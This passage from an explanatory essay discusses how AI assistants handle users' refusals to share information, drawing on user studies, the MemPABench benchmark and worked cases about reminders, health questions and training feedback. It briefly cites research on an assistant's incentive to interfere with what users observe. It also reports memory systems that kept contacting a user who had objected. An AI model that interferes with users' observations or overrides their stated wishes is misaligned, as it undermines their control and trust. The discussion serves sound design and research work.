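Participants did not always welcome accurate inferences. Of the 166 inferences they considered accurate, 23 did not seem useful for the system to know. Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, with an average comfort of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising. Fifteen participants worried about how the system could have worked something out, including one who saw a guess that she was socially isolated.

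Participants also cared about who would use an inference and why.

| Use of the inference | Average comfort, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The AI platform improves future conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers choose relevant ads | 2.58 |
| Third-party tools personalise actions | 2.34 |

Because each question paired one recipient with one use, the ratings cannot show whether the recipient or the use mattered more. In interviews, participants mentioned both. They also objected when the system treated material from a task, such as a class assignment, as a lasting fact about them.

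A study of this size can reveal objections that a developer might not have considered, but it cannot show how common they are. Even if the participants had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of users uncomfortable with at least one inference would run from about 52% to 94%. But all of them were from the United States, and they were younger and more familiar with AI than most people. The 215 ratings are also not independent, since each person gave about 12.

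The study is also limited as evidence about refusals. Participants needed enough saved chats for the tool to analyse and had to be willing to upload them, so people who keep no history or object strongly to such analysis were unlikely to take part. The study did not test inferences about anything participants had deliberately withheld. Its results therefore apply more to people who share information than to people who withhold it, who may be less comfortable with the platform itself.

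### The burden of asking again

Asking people what they want is usually better than guessing. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that letting people state their preferences directly can remove one incentive for an assistant to interfere with what they see, namely to learn from their choices. But asking again after someone has refused to answer can pressure them.

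Suppose an answer would be worth 4 to the user over the next year, and being asked again would burden them by 0.5. If there is a 5% chance that the user will now answer, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, which is less than the burden, so the assistant should not ask. It should ask only if the chance is above 12.5%. Time alone may not raise the chance that much, but a request for a feature that needs the information might.

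The assistant also has to remember the refusal. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants learn how people want to be helped, such as when to ask for confirmation and how to request missing information. In their benchmark, MemPABench, four simulated users each took part in 99 sessions over four months and revealed their preferences by reacting to what the assistant did.

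An assistant that kept its memory in a file and read the whole file each time chose the right behaviour in 59.2% of tests, compared with 49.6% for one without memory and 45.2% for random choice. Three systems that retrieved selected memories scored about 50%. They often failed to find the relevant preference, which appeared in only 7 of the 334 inputs the researchers examined. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All three systems had stored the objection, but none retrieved it, and the assistant chose to keep contacting the user.

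With file memory, the assistant made a different mistake. When a preference differed between work and personal life, the assistant applied the preference from one setting to the other in 26.9% of cases. If a user refuses a question at work, the assistant might not ask it at home, where it would be useful, or the reverse.

When the researchers gave the models the correct preference directly, the models chose the right behaviour at least 96% of the time for every user. This suggests that a developer should store a refusal and its scope as an explicit setting, and give it to the model whenever it applies. For a clear rule such as "do not ask about health", ordinary software could block such questions without relying on the model.

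The benchmark measures whether assistants remember preferences, not how much repeated questions bother people. Its users were simulated, and their preferences covered much more than refusals. The results show that an assistant may easily repeat an unwanted question, but justifying the burden of 0.5 in the calculation above would require studies of real users.

### Three cases

The following decisions assume that the user acted deliberately.

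| | Activity record switched off | Health question declined | Thumbs-up after opting out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask? | Once, about evening reminders | Once, with the reason | Once, at the first rating |
| Ask again? | Only if the user requests something that needs the answer | Only if a new request creates a new danger | Only if the user reopens the training setting |
| Store | The setting, who changed it and any direct answer | Nothing about the question after the conversation | The rating, in the user's own account, and the answer about training |
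| Reversible default | Hold optional reminders until morning | Give advice that is safe whatever the answer | Keep the rating and the chat out of training |

If a user switches off the activity record, the assistant should not reconstruct it from other data, but it can probably still ask a plain question about reminders. The best time to ask is when the assistant first has an optional reminder for the evening, because the user can then see why the answer matters. The assistant should not use the question to invite the user to turn the record back on.

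Until the user answers, holding reminders is the better default. In the earlier calculations, silence was the better choice for optional reminders even when the refusal was not taken into account. The user can still read a held reminder in the morning, but the assistant cannot undo a disturbance. If the user sets a reminder for 8 p.m., the assistant should follow that instruction. Medication reminders also need an agreed time, because a delay until morning could be harmful.

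Suppose a user asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache. The assistant asks whether they take blood thinners, since the combination can cause serious bleeding, and the user declines to say. The assistant should explain the danger, advise anyone on blood thinners not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved it, and suggest checking with a pharmacist. The user can then apply the warning without revealing anything.

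An assistant can warn about blood thinners without inferring anything from a user's refusal to say whether they take them. Suppose unsafe advice to someone on blood thinners is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary warning. The warning is then worthwhile if the chance that the user takes them is above 1/101, or about 1%. If 3% of all users take blood thinners, and 12% of those who decline to answer do, the possible harm is large enough to justify the warning at either rate, so ignoring the refusal doesn't change the decision.

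Pressing a user for an answer could make them less safe. Nissenbaum points out that patients who worry about where their information will go may lie to doctors or avoid them. If the user later describes vomiting blood, the assistant should urge them to get emergency help, whatever they have or haven't said about their medicines.

A lasting note that the user declined a question about blood thinners would itself be sensitive, so the assistant should not keep one. It may therefore ask the same question months later, but this drawback is acceptable when safety is at stake. A user who dislikes being asked could save a general instruction to give warnings without asking about their health.

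A thumbs-up is a harder case because the user has shared one signal after withholding another. In Gemini, for example, sending feedback can let Google train on a chat even when Keep activity is off, so a user who praises an answer could give up some of the protection they chose.

Rumbold and Wilson's argument suggests that a user who did not realise that rating an answer could let the developer train on the chat has not waived anything. If consent is an act of communication, as Mainz suggests it might be, pressing a button with a clear notice could count as permission even if the user failed to read the notice. A developer can avoid relying on either theory by asking at the first rating whether it may use the rating and the chat for training, with "no" already selected. Unless the user agrees, the thumbs-up shows only that they liked the answer. The assistant may still use it to adjust later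 answers to that user if they allow memory.

Leaving the chat out of training is also easier to reverse than including it. The developer can add it later if the user agrees, but removing it from a trained model is much harder. Ogbogu cites research suggesting that even advanced editing methods often leave recoverable traces of information they were supposed to delete.

The developer loses information by using feedback only from people who allow training, since their tastes may differ from other users' tastes. The developer therefore has reason to test how much the missing ratings could change a conclusion, or to ask more people for permission once, but a thumbs-up from someone who hasn't allowed training is still not permission to use it for that purpose.
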